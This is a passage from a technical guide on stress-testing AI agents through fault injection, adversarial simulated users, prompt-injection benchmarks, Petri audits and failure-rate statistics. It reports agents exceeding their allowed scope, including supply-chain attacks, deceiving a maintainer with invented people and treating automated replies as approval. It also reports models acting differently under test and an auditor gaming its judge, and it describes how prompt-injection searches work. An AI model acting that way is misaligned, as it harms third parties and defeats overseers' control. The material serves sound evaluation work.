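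Formal rules and model judges have different enough weaknesses that the choice between them can be made clause by clause. Permissions, budgets, deadlines and the order of steps belong in formal rules because they depend on facts that a log can record. These are also the clauses where a persuasive customer would gain most by getting a model to change its verdict. Tone, distress and the many situations that nobody listed are better left to a model, provided that its verdict can only add caution. In the shop, the model could then send any conversation to a person, but it could not approve a $250 refund.

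## Generating test runs that make an agent fail

In the kettle run the agent broke R1, but the run did not test R3, the limit of one refund per order, because the refund tool responded at once and the agent had no reason to pay again. To test R3, testers need runs in which something goes wrong. They can script the problems they foresee. To find others, they can use software to vary the conditions of a run and save each counterexample, a run that violates a contract, for replay.

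### A search for the smallest disturbance

A tester can change the task, the data, the tools or the user, at any step and in any combination, which leaves far too many variations to try them all. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, treat the problem as a search for the cheapest disturbance that makes a run fail:

$$\delta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{cost}(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{Fail}\big(\text{Exec}(x, \kappa, z, \delta)\big) = 1$$

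Here $x$ is the task, $\kappa$ the configuration of the agent (its prompts, tools and rules), and $z$ the random seed. The disturbance $\delta$ is a schedule with one entry per step, most of them empty, and $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the tester allows. Exec runs the agent and returns the trajectory. The cost of each entry is

$$\text{cost}(\delta_t) = c_{\text{tok}}\,|\Delta\text{tokens}| + c_{\text{hook}}\,n_{\text{hooks}} + c_{\text{mag}}\,\eta$$

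The terms are the number of word fragments changed in any text, the number of faults switched on, and how strongly the software distorts a tool's reply. A budget $B$ caps the total over the run. Paduraru and colleagues do not specify the three weights. If text changes have a low weight, the search will mostly reword the customer's message, and if faults have a low weight, it will mostly break tools.

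Software also has to record the run in a form that contracts can check. Paduraru and colleagues call this record a *message-action trace*. Each step's entry contains the acting agent and its role, a summary of the state, the action, the reply, links from claims to their evidence, and the verdict of every contract checked at that step. *Step contracts* apply to a single entry and *trace contracts* to the run so far, so the software can identify the first step that broke a rule. The formula above counts only violations of trace contracts as failures. Checking R5 requires only one entry, so a shop could write it as a step contract. But the search would then ignore stale order data unless the shop also listed R5 among the trace contracts.

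The software is allowed four kinds of disturbance. It can reword a prompt or add distractions to it, delay or corrupt a tool's reply, shuffle or cut the documents the agent retrieves, and insert or reorder notes in the agent's memory. The search for failures can be random, evolutionary or learned. A learned adversary receives a filtered summary of each step and picks the next disturbance. It earns points for violations and loses points for the disturbances it uses and for failures that don't recur on replay.

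A separate layer of the framework injects ordinary faults, such as timeouts and stale copies, where the agent connects to its services, retrieved documents and memory. A contract called *containment* requires the system to detect each fault within a set number of steps and respond within a further set number, for example by retrying or asking a person. The final response must also satisfy all the other contracts.

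Paduraru and colleagues define the method and its measures but report no empirical study. They say experiments are under way, so nobody knows yet whether this search works better than random changes given the same resources. The only evidence so far is for tools that do parts of what the method does.

### A refund paid twice

In a constructed run, a verified customer asks for the price of a $64 kettle. The refund succeeds, but its confirmation never arrives.

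| Step | Action | Reply to the agent | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up the order | $64, delivered, no earlier refund | $0 |
| 1 | Verify the customer's identity | Check passed | $0 |
| 2 | Issue a refund of $64 | None within 30 seconds | $64 |
| 3 | Issue a refund of $64 | Success | $128 |
| 4 | Tell the customer that $64 is on its way | Delivered | $128 |
| 5 | Stop | | $128 |

The agent breaks R3 at step 3. It detects the timeout and responds by retrying, as containment requires, but the retry causes the violation. The run counts as a failure only because all other contracts must still hold. A tester who counted recoveries without checking those contracts would have recorded a success.

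A search usually finds such a run with unnecessary changes mixed in. Suppose it stopped at a schedule with three changes: it reworded the complaint (12 tokens), slowed down the order lookup, and suppressed the refund confirmation. With weights of 0.05 per token and 1 per fault, the schedule has a total weight of 2.6. To find out which changes matter, the tester removes them one at a time and runs each version ten times.

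| Changes in force (constructed) | Runs out of 10 that break R3 |
|---|---|
| Rewording, slow lookup, lost confirmation | 8 |
| Slow lookup, lost confirmation | 8 |
| Lost confirmation | 7 |
| Rewording, slow lookup | 0 |
| Refund request lost before it reaches the tool | 0 |

The lost confirmation alone is enough to make the agent fail, at a cost of 1. Each version has to be run several times because the agent sometimes looks up the order again before it retries. With a single run per version, the tester could easily have kept a change that had no effect or discarded the one that mattered. The last row narrows the dangerous fault to a timeout *after* payment, because if the request itself gets lost, no money moves and a retry is harmless.

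When a failing test run contains dozens of changes, removing them one at a time takes too long. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002 for ordinary programs, removes large groups first, then tries smaller ones if the failure disappears. It ends with a set from which no single change can be removed without making the failure disappear, though a smaller set that causes the failure may exist. If the agent behaves differently from run to run, this guarantee is only statistical.

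*Counterfactual replay* tests a suspected cause more directly. The tester saves the state just before the reply at step 2, then continues from there many times with the confirmation and many times without it. The runs are identical up to that point, so a difference in the share of double refunds comes from the confirmation or from chance. The saved state has to include the simulated bank as well as the conversation. If the tester restores only the conversation, the replay starts with the $128 paid out by the end of the original run instead of the $64 paid out by the saved point. *AgentCheck* (2026) offers a version of this for tool replies. The software records a run, changes the response of a chosen tool call and shows the runs side by side. Counterfactual replay can test only variations of runs that testers already have.

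The reduced failure then becomes a regression test, which the shop runs again after every change to the model, the prompts or the tools. Paduraru and colleagues store the seed, the tools' replies, the retrieved documents and the fault schedule for this purpose. However, recorded replies don't cover new calls. If the shop fixes the problem by having the agent check the order's refund history before any retry, the recording has no reply to that check. A small simulator that keeps track of payments would answer it, and would also work with a different repair, such as a refund tool that recognises a repeated request.

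Paduraru and colleagues keep the collection from growing without end by labelling each failure with the contract it violated first, the type of action, the interface, the risk level and the kind of disturbance. The shop can then keep a small set of runs that covers every serious contract and each combination of labels it has seen, along with some ordinary tasks that should pass.

### Simulated users and a trained auditor

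The simplest way to produce varied conversations is to have a language model play the customer. The tester supplies a situation and a goal, the model writes the messages, and the agent's actions are checked against the contracts. Without a signal that steers it toward failures, the model just pursues its goal, such as a refund for a kettle, and gets the agent to break a rule only by accident.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, train such a customer, the auditor, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The target is a flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 policies. The auditor is a much smaller model than the target and sees only the target's public replies. At each training step, it writes four possible messages for the same point in a conversation. The software continues the conversation for three turns after each message,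 scores the results and adjusts the auditor to favour the messages that scored higher. Training starts with short conversations and lengthens them to 14 turns.

The main part of the reward is

$$r_{\text{viol}} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \sigma_i\, \mathbf{1}[\text{policy } i \text{ violated}]\; d(n_i)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the severity of the policy and $n_i$ counts its violations so far in the conversation. The factor $d$ is 1 for the first violation, 0.5 for the second and 0 after that, so the auditor gains nothing by repeating one easy trick. Further terms reward it for reaching new tools and for finding rarely violated policies, and penalise messages that no customer would write.

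Across 50 new scenarios, the best trained auditors exposed violations of 12 of the 20 policies, compared with seven for a larger untrained model and one for random scenarios without a trained auditor. Some of the auditors' success came from errors by the language model that judged violations of four of the policies during training. When two of the researchers labelled 208 of its cases by hand, its verdicts matched theirs in only 39.6%. The judge also flagged more and more violations of the policy that requires the agent to ask for confirmation before it changes a booking, from 133 to 302, because the auditor had learned to trigger the judge's mistakes. A fixed check confirmed none of these violations. With fixed checks throughout, the best auditors' total falls from 12 policies to 11 and the untrained model's stays at seven.

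A cooperative simulated customer, which only tried to complete a booking, exposed 12 under the same fixed checks. It finished bookings, and one policy applies only at that point. The trained auditor rarely got that far. In one set of 50 conversations, the agent searched for flights 461 times, placed six holds, made three bookings and cancelled nothing. A similar auditor for the shop would test the order lookup thoroughly and the refund hardly at all. Starting the auditor from a saved state in which the agent is about to pay would probably help, though Mishra and colleagues did not try it.

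The results also transfer unevenly to other models and benchmarks. In an agent built on a different model, the auditor exposed violations of eight of the 20 policies. On τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ² customer-service benchmark, training more than doubled the number of violations but raised the number of policies violated only from two to three out of ten. The results for each method come from one trained auditor, so differences of one or two policies may be due to chance.

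### Faults in the tools

Engineers at Netflix popularized chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in live services. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents and combines it with repeated runs and reworded tasks. The input is a working task and a list of faults with their timing. The simplest injector picks faults at random, with no search signal to guide its choices, so its value depends heavily on the list.

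*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of faults from reported problems with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects and had a language model classify them. Two researchers checked 117 threads by hand. Of the 14,829 threads that described a failure, about 70% concerned an explicit error message, and most of the rest concerned wrong or malformed output or a call that never returned.

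MCP-Injector is software that sits between the agent and its tools. It reads each request, decides whether to inject a fault, alters or withholds the reply if so, and logs what it did. The study tested 25 tasks with two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions (no injector, an idle injector and an active one), repeating each combination three times for a total of 1,350 runs. Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Under faults, the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model, though the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest difference.

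The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because 91% of the faults in the profile are permanent. If a tool is broken for the whole run, a good agent may have no way to finish the task and should say so. The score also comes from a language model that grades quality rather than checking rules. In about 6% of the runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without using the tools properly. One agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Answers of this kind were nearly as common in runs without faults.

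MCP-Injector would also have trouble finding the double refund. Its explicit errors and dropped calls, together about 79% of the profile, stop the request before it reaches the tool, so no first payment exists for the agent to duplicate. Temporary faults are the ones that invite a successful retry, and temporary or intermittent faults made up nine of the 1,905 that the software injected. AgentCheck changes the reply after the tool has acted, which is the right place for this failure. In its tests of five agent configurations, agents passed about 92% of the cases with execution faults and under half of those with faulty data. A visible error prompts an agent to react, whereas a wrong number looks like any other number. (The configurations used fairly old models, including GPT-4.1 mini.)

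When an agent does act on a false reply, the tester may want to conclude that it ignored evidence. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, show how often that conclusion is premature. One of their faults is the mirror image of the lost confirmation: the tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation but leaves it as it was. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. Write $T_E$ for the step at which contradicting evidence has reached the agent and $T_S$ for the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact. The agent disregarded available evidence only if

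$$T_E < T_S$$

and it then went on to rely on the false reply. In 1,191 runs with injected faults, He and colleagues found 44 in which the agent relied on the fault and contradicting evidence turned up at some point. The evidence came in time in 17 of them and too late in the other 27. Those 27 runs still expose a weakness, namely that the agent didn't check before it spoke, but the remedy is an earlier check and not better attention to what the agent already knows.

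### Altered data and hostile text

A tool can also work correctly but return facts that are difficult for the agent to handle. A tester can *mutate the environment* by taking a task with a known correct outcome and changing the underlying records. For the refund agent, the software could move the price to either side of R2's limit, add an earlier refund, or set the last update to 61 minutes ago. Contracts can help guide the search for failures, since a refund based on data 58 minutes old is closer to breaking R5 than one based on data two minutes old.

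A mutation may change the right answer to a test. If the order already has a refund, the agent should refuse a second one, and an oracle that still requires a payment will wrongly fail the agent for refusing. Mutations also cover only the fields that somebody thought to vary.

Tools return some text written by strangers, such as emails, reviews and delivery notes. An attacker can put instructions in this text, as in the memo on Tom's payment request, and divert the agent from its user's task. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests this on a larger scale. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking settings, and 629 security cases that each combine a user task with an attacker's goal. The software places the attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read. After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated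 world to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it fulfilled the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo remains in use, mainly as a set of ready-made tasks. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses it as one of three workloads, corrupting two bits in one of the model's weights and leaving the tools unchanged. AgentDojo is dated as a search method because it only tests agents against prepared attacks. Its final check is also coarse, since it only looks at whether the agent fulfilled the attacker's goal. If an agent follows the hostile text for five steps and then fails for an unrelated reason, the check does not record a successful attack.

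Newer tools use what the agent does during a run to guide the search for attacks. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents a search that scores both whether an attack succeeded and how far the inserted content redirected the agent. A near miss therefore scores higher than an attempt the agent ignored, and the search can build on it. This method completed more attacks than fixed templates and other automatic methods did, although the target in the main experiment was a small model with four billion parameters.

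*T-MAP* (2026) describes an evolutionary search run mostly by language models. One model analyzes why earlier attempts succeeded or failed, and another uses that analysis to write a new attempt. The software also keeps a graph of which tool calls have worked in sequence. A judge model then checks whether the agent carried out the harmful action with its tools, since merely agreeing to do it doesn't count. Any such search can miss other kinds of failure because it builds on what has already worked, and its results depend on how well the models analyze the runs.

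### Petri: a model that invents the whole scenario

The methods above start from an existing task or a simulated world. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, needs only a short description of a situation, called the *seed instruction*. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a language model acting as auditor reads the seed, writes a system prompt for the target model, declares some tools and sends the first message as the user. The target answers or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real tool runs. The auditor then decides what to send next. When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores the target from 1 to 10 on each of a list of behaviours, citing the messages it relied on. The judge also scores the quality of the audit, including whether the scenario was plausible and whether the conversation repeated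 itself.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The target retains nothing of the abandoned branch, while the auditor remembers all of it and can try a gentler wording or a different tool result. This resembles counterfactual replay, but the auditor can change several things at once, so comparing branches doesn't isolate a cause. Separate audits are even harder to compare because, as *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out, the auditor invents new data and user replies each time, so two runs of the same seed may differ in many details.

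Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) brought the number of seeds to 181. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditor models, which produced 362 transcripts per target, and had three judge models score them. Petri 2.0 also has a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Petri 3.0 separates the auditor and the target so that users can adapt each. Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so that no AI company controls it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the release and the handover on 8 May. Anthropic's companion tool, Bloom, generates many tests of one chosen behaviour, whereas Petri covers a broad range of behaviours.

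An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software it would run in when deployed. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target then sees its real system prompt and tool definitions. Dish supports coding agents such as Claude Code, so the shop would have to build an equivalent for its refund agent.

Petri usually scores dispositions such as deception or flattery, so a 4 for "concerning" behaviour doesn't show whether the agent broke R3. The shop could run its own contracts over the transcripts, but the auditor invents the ledger in them. If the auditor reports a refund at turn 3 and omits it by turn 12, the agent may pay twice because of the auditor's mistake. Petri is therefore better for suggesting situations that nobody had thought of, which the shop can then rebuild in a simulator that keeps a consistent ledger.

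### Looking for the likeliest failure

The cheapest disturbance may also be a very rare one. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way to fail instead. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and researchers later applied it to self-driving cars, for example at a pedestrian crossing. In its basic form the problem is

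$$\max_{\delta_{0:T}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p(\delta_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{Fail}(\tau) = 1$$

where $p(\delta_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of a disturbance, such as sensor noise or a pilot's late reaction, in the current state. At every step the search picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability, which is a small penalty for common events and a large one for rare events. If the simulation ends without a failure, the search receives a further penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Over many simulations, a learning algorithm or a tree search moves towards failures that need little bad luck.

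Another constructed example shows how a search for the fewest faults differs from adaptive stress testing. The shop has repaired its agent, which now reads the order record before any retry, but two schedules still lead to a double refund. In the first, the refund tool carries out a single request twice, which happens in 1 of 100,000 calls. In the second, the confirmation times out (1 in 200) and the order record is slow to show the payment (1 in 10), so the agent finds no payment and pays again. If the two delays are independent, they coincide in 1 of 2,000 refunds. The search for the fewest faults returns the first schedule because it needs only one. Adaptive stress testing returns the second, which is 50 times as likely and which the shop can address by changing the agent.

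The method is hard to transfer to language-model agents for two reasons. First, aviation researchers can estimate probabilities from large collections of recorded flights. A shop can count its timeouts, but nobody knows the probability that a customer will phrase a complaint in a particular way. The fault profile of Iannillo and colleagues doesn't supply the missing probabilities, because it describes how often people report each kind of problem, not how often a call fails. Second, many of the shop's rules have no natural measure of distance to failure. The distance between two aircraft shows how close they came to colliding, but the number of refunds on an order doesn't show how close the agent came to issuing a second one. The shop would have to construct a measure, such as whether the agent prepared a second payment without sending it.

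### Failures that never happen and failures that take weeks

A search keeps any test run that breaks a rule, however unlikely the circumstances. It might find that the agent violates R5 when the order tool's clock jumps back three hours while the customer switches language mid-sentence. A shop that fixes many such failures spends its time on accidents that will never occur, and may make the agent worse at handling ordinary complaints. Rarity is not a reason to ignore failures caused by hostile text, however, because an attacker can create a rare combination on purpose.

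Anthropic measures the realism of Petri's audits with a *realism win rate*. A judge model sees an audit next to a transcript from real use and has to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, the audit would win half the time. Realism matters because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* has the target model criticise each of the auditor's proposed moves and choose the most realistic of several versions. This tripled the win rate for three of the four models tested, but the rate remained below 50%. The researchers also used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with many rollbacks, which typically produced eight or nine branches. The worst branch contained more troubling behaviour than the realistic audits did, but even the most realistic branch was much less convincing. A tester with a fixed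 computing budget therefore has to choose between finding more failures and finding more believable ones. Anthropic had a related problem with Petri 2.0. Once the opportunities for misconduct were less conspicuous and came later in the conversation, some models overlooked them, so a lower score could mean that the model had missed the opportunity.

Generating failures that develop over many runs is harder than filtering out implausible ones. Suppose the refund agent may write notes for later runs. After a week it notes that complaints about a certain courier are nearly always genuine. Some days later it adds that identity checks annoy these customers, and in the 41st run it pays one of them without a check. Each of the first 40 runs satisfies all five rules. A generator that starts every run with an empty memory can never produce the 41st. The conversations in PROBE's evaluation lasted at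 most eight turns, and the standard Petri audits in the realism study lasted at most 30.

In the framework of Paduraru and colleagues, a tester can insert a misleading note into the agent's memory, or carry memory from task to task and count the steps until the first violation. Inserting a note shows how the agent acts on a bad memory. To learn whether the agent would write such a note itself, the tester can carry memory along, but this takes many more runs. If each candidate takes 40 complaints, a search through 1,000 candidates takes 40,000 runs. The shop can shorten this by copying the live agent's memory every week, removing customers' details, and starting the tests from the copies. The tests would then include the habits the agent has acquired in use, although a test from this week's copy can't reveal what the agent will write down next week.

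## What test results show about failure rates

After a search for failures, the shop has a folder of counterexamples: double refunds, late handovers, and payments without an identity check. One run is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but the folder can't be used to estimate how often customers will run into it. For that, the shop needs a *sample*, a set of runs with a known relation to the agent's everyday work.

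### From found failures to a rate

Search software deliberately looks for conditions that make an agent fail, so the share of its runs that fail depends mainly on how good it is at finding them. In the constructed double-refund tests, the tester suppressed the confirmation in ten runs, and the agent paid twice in seven of them. That 70% rate applies only to refunds whose confirmation is lost. If the refund tool loses one confirmation in 200 in everyday use, double refunds from this cause should occur in about 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.35% of refunds.

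*Importance weighting* extends this calculation to a whole test suite. The tester draws each disturbance $\delta_i$ from a test distribution $q$, in which trouble is common, and corrects for its true probability $p$ in everyday use:

$$\hat{P}(\text{Fail}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\delta_i)}{q(\delta_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]$$

Suppose the tester suppresses the confirmation in 100 of 200 runs, and 70 of those 100 end in a double refund. The other 100 runs are clean. Confirmations are normally lost in 0.5% of runs, so each failure has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. The 70 failures therefore add up to 0.7, and the estimated failure rate is 0.7/200, again 0.35%, although 35% of the test runs failed. Without the extra faults, 200 runs would contain about one lost confirmation, and the tester would have an even chance of seeing no double refund at all.

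Each undisturbed run has a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate to about 1.3%. The extra faults make the estimate more precise only for the hazard the tester already knew about.

Both probabilities also have to be known. The software can record $q$ if it picks disturbances at random, and $q$ must give some chance to everything that can cause a failure in everyday use. A search that only repeats whatever did damage last time doesn't meet this condition. The shop can estimate $p$ for lost confirmations by counting them. Adaptive stress testing already lacked probabilities for customers' wording, so there the shop does better to draw complaints at random from its own records.

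OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, in two kinds of safety test. In the first, OpenAI chose the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in a place the agent had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that place in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In the second, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write the next turn. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of them for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%). The tests measure different kinds of misbehaviour, so their results are not estimates of the same failure rate. Only the replay resembles a sample of ordinary work, and even it would rarely reveal a failure that needs several turns to develop, because each model wrote only one turn per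 task.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 independent runs, drawn from ordinary complaints, without breaking a rule. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A rate of 1% is therefore the most that the test allows at 95% confidence. In general, the limit solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

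A shop that handles 200 refunds a day could pass this test and still average two violations a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

These limits assume that the tester fixed the number of runs beforehand. A tester who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will report a limit that is too low. It is safer to stop when the estimate is precise enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

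Small tests can look very convincing. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$), so a demonstration of eight perfect runs is weak evidence of reliability. The same calculation underlies *pass^k*, a measure that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate is

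$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it succeeds in all of $k = 8$ attempts is 20%. Eight attempts picked at random from the ten are all successes only if the failed one is among the two left out, which has a 2 in 10 chance. A single task gives a very rough estimate, so the average needs to cover many tasks.

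Like the repeated attempts in DetourBench, pass^k distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each of ten tasks has a pass^8 of 43%, while an agent that always solves nine and always fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is easier to deploy because the shop can send the tenth kind of complaint to a person.

Some variation between attempts is acceptable, and Mirto and colleagues argue that validation must describe what that variation looks like. If the refund agent receives ten identical complaints, it hardly matters if some end in a handover and others in a refund, but none may end in a refund to an unverified stranger.

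A later AISI test produced perfect scores from few runs. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 78%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a dangerous capability, because one success proves that the model has it. A more serious problem is that a setup error gave both models more initial access than AISI had intended, which more runs with the same error would not have fixed.

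### Few failures and shared causes

If a test of 25 actions contains two unsafe ones, the observed rate is 8%. The usual textbook margin of error gives a range from −3% to 19%, which is absurd at the lower end. The *Wilson interval* avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.08$, $n = 25$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs from about 2% to 25%.

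Even this interval is too narrow if the actions came from the same few sessions. An agent that has skipped one identity check may skip the next for the same reason. With $m$ actions per session and a correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ actions contain about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For five sessions of five actions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 25 actions are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 1% to 41%. If all 25 come from one session, the tester can't estimate how sessions differ, so no formula can correct the interval. The shop should count whole runs and start each from a fresh state unless it wants to study memory.

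### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a test in which seven models had to break into simulated company networks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

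As a counterexample, this is strong evidence. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it did so outside a simulation. As a sample, 10 of 122 is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. That figure pools very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
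| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate would have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the nine affected Mythos 5 runs are closer to one event and its consequences than to nine separate events. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

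A company can't treat 8% as a forecast for its own agents, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The word "unsanctioned" needs some care too, because the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but, as OpenAI notes in its own account, did not explicitly state how the agents could use the open internet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The incident suggests that a company should restrict the network where it can rather than rely on an agent's restraint.

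### A rate that one instruction changed

AISI then simulated similar circumstances, with a difficult hacking challenge, internet access that seemed to be on by accident, and a history of failed attempts. Language models simulated all the tools, so the agents could not reach any real system. The cyber classifiers were again off. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

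Percentages are hard to interpret without the number of runs. These two figures could come from 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, or from 140 and 30 in 480 runs each. The confidence interval for Astra would be 18% to 43% with 48 runs and 25% to 33% with 480.

The comparison between models is more useful than either percentage because the models faced the same situation. The absolute rate depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card reports AISI results in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the prompt didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when it more explicitly ruled the internet out, a thirtyfold drop. The 12% is too far from 29.2% for chance to explain the difference, so the two figures probably come from different mixes of scenarios or different ways of counting. The interval for 2 of 500 is 0.1% to 1.4%, so a clear instruction helps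 a great deal but doesn't replace a barrier.

Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, according to the card, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Help Net Security says the automated reply told the model to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The refund agent could break R2 in the same way if it asked for approval of a $250 refund at the weekend and got an out-of-office reply, so its tests should include that case.

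AISI's simulation gave Astra nearly impossible hacking tasks with Astra's classifiers off. The product has them on, and few customers assign such tasks, so 29.2% does not estimate the share of customers' tasks in which Astra will attack someone. The simulation also does not show that the classifiers would stop every attempt.

If a failure is serious enough, a few counterexamples justify delaying a release, even when the developer doesn't know the failure rate. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, late September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.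 In TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. AISI's results therefore don't directly measure the product that customers use.

### Coverage finds gaps but doesn't bound the rate

Testers can also judge a test suite by what it has exercised. *Rule coverage* is the share of rules whose trigger occurred in at least one run. *Sequence coverage* counts the orders in which the agent used its tools. The refund agent's five tools allow 25 pairs of successive calls and 125 triples, but nearly ten million sequences of ten calls, so testers usually stop at pairs or triples. *Fault coverage* records which kinds of fault the tests injected into each tool. Four kinds of fault in each of five tools make 20 combinations, which can be paired in 190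 ways.

Low coverage shows what a test suite has left untested. If no test contains a failed identity check, the suite provides no evidence about R4, however many runs it includes. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, the trained auditor's conversations produced hundreds of flight searches but no cancellation, a gap that a simple count of tool calls reveals.

High coverage shows much less. A suite can cover all 25 pairs with one run each, but one clean run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 95% in the situation it tested. The categories can also be too coarse. "Verify, then refund" counts as covered whether the amount was $64 or $640, and whether the agent's memory was empty or contained a note that identity checks annoy people. To get a bound on the failure rate, the shop has to estimate a rate $p_c$ for each category $c$ and weight it by $w_c$, the category's share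 of real complaints:

$$P(\text{Fail}) = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

Estimating a failure rate requires repeated runs in each category, sampled to resemble the real complaints in that category, and a figure for how common each category is. Test coverage does not provide either of these.

### When the verdicts are wrong

Every rate so far assumes that the oracle judges each run correctly. Suppose a judge catches a share $r$ of the real violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless runs. If the true failure rate is $p$, then

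$$\text{share flagged} = p\,r + (1-p)\,f$$

With $p = 1\%$, $r = 90\%$ and $f = 2\%$, the judge flags about nine of 300 runs, although only three of the 300 contain a violation. If the shop knows $r$ and $f$, it can solve the equation for $p$. Missed violations weaken a clean result more than false alarms do. If a judge misses half of all violations and flags nothing in 300 runs, the upper limit on the true rate is about 2%, not 1%.

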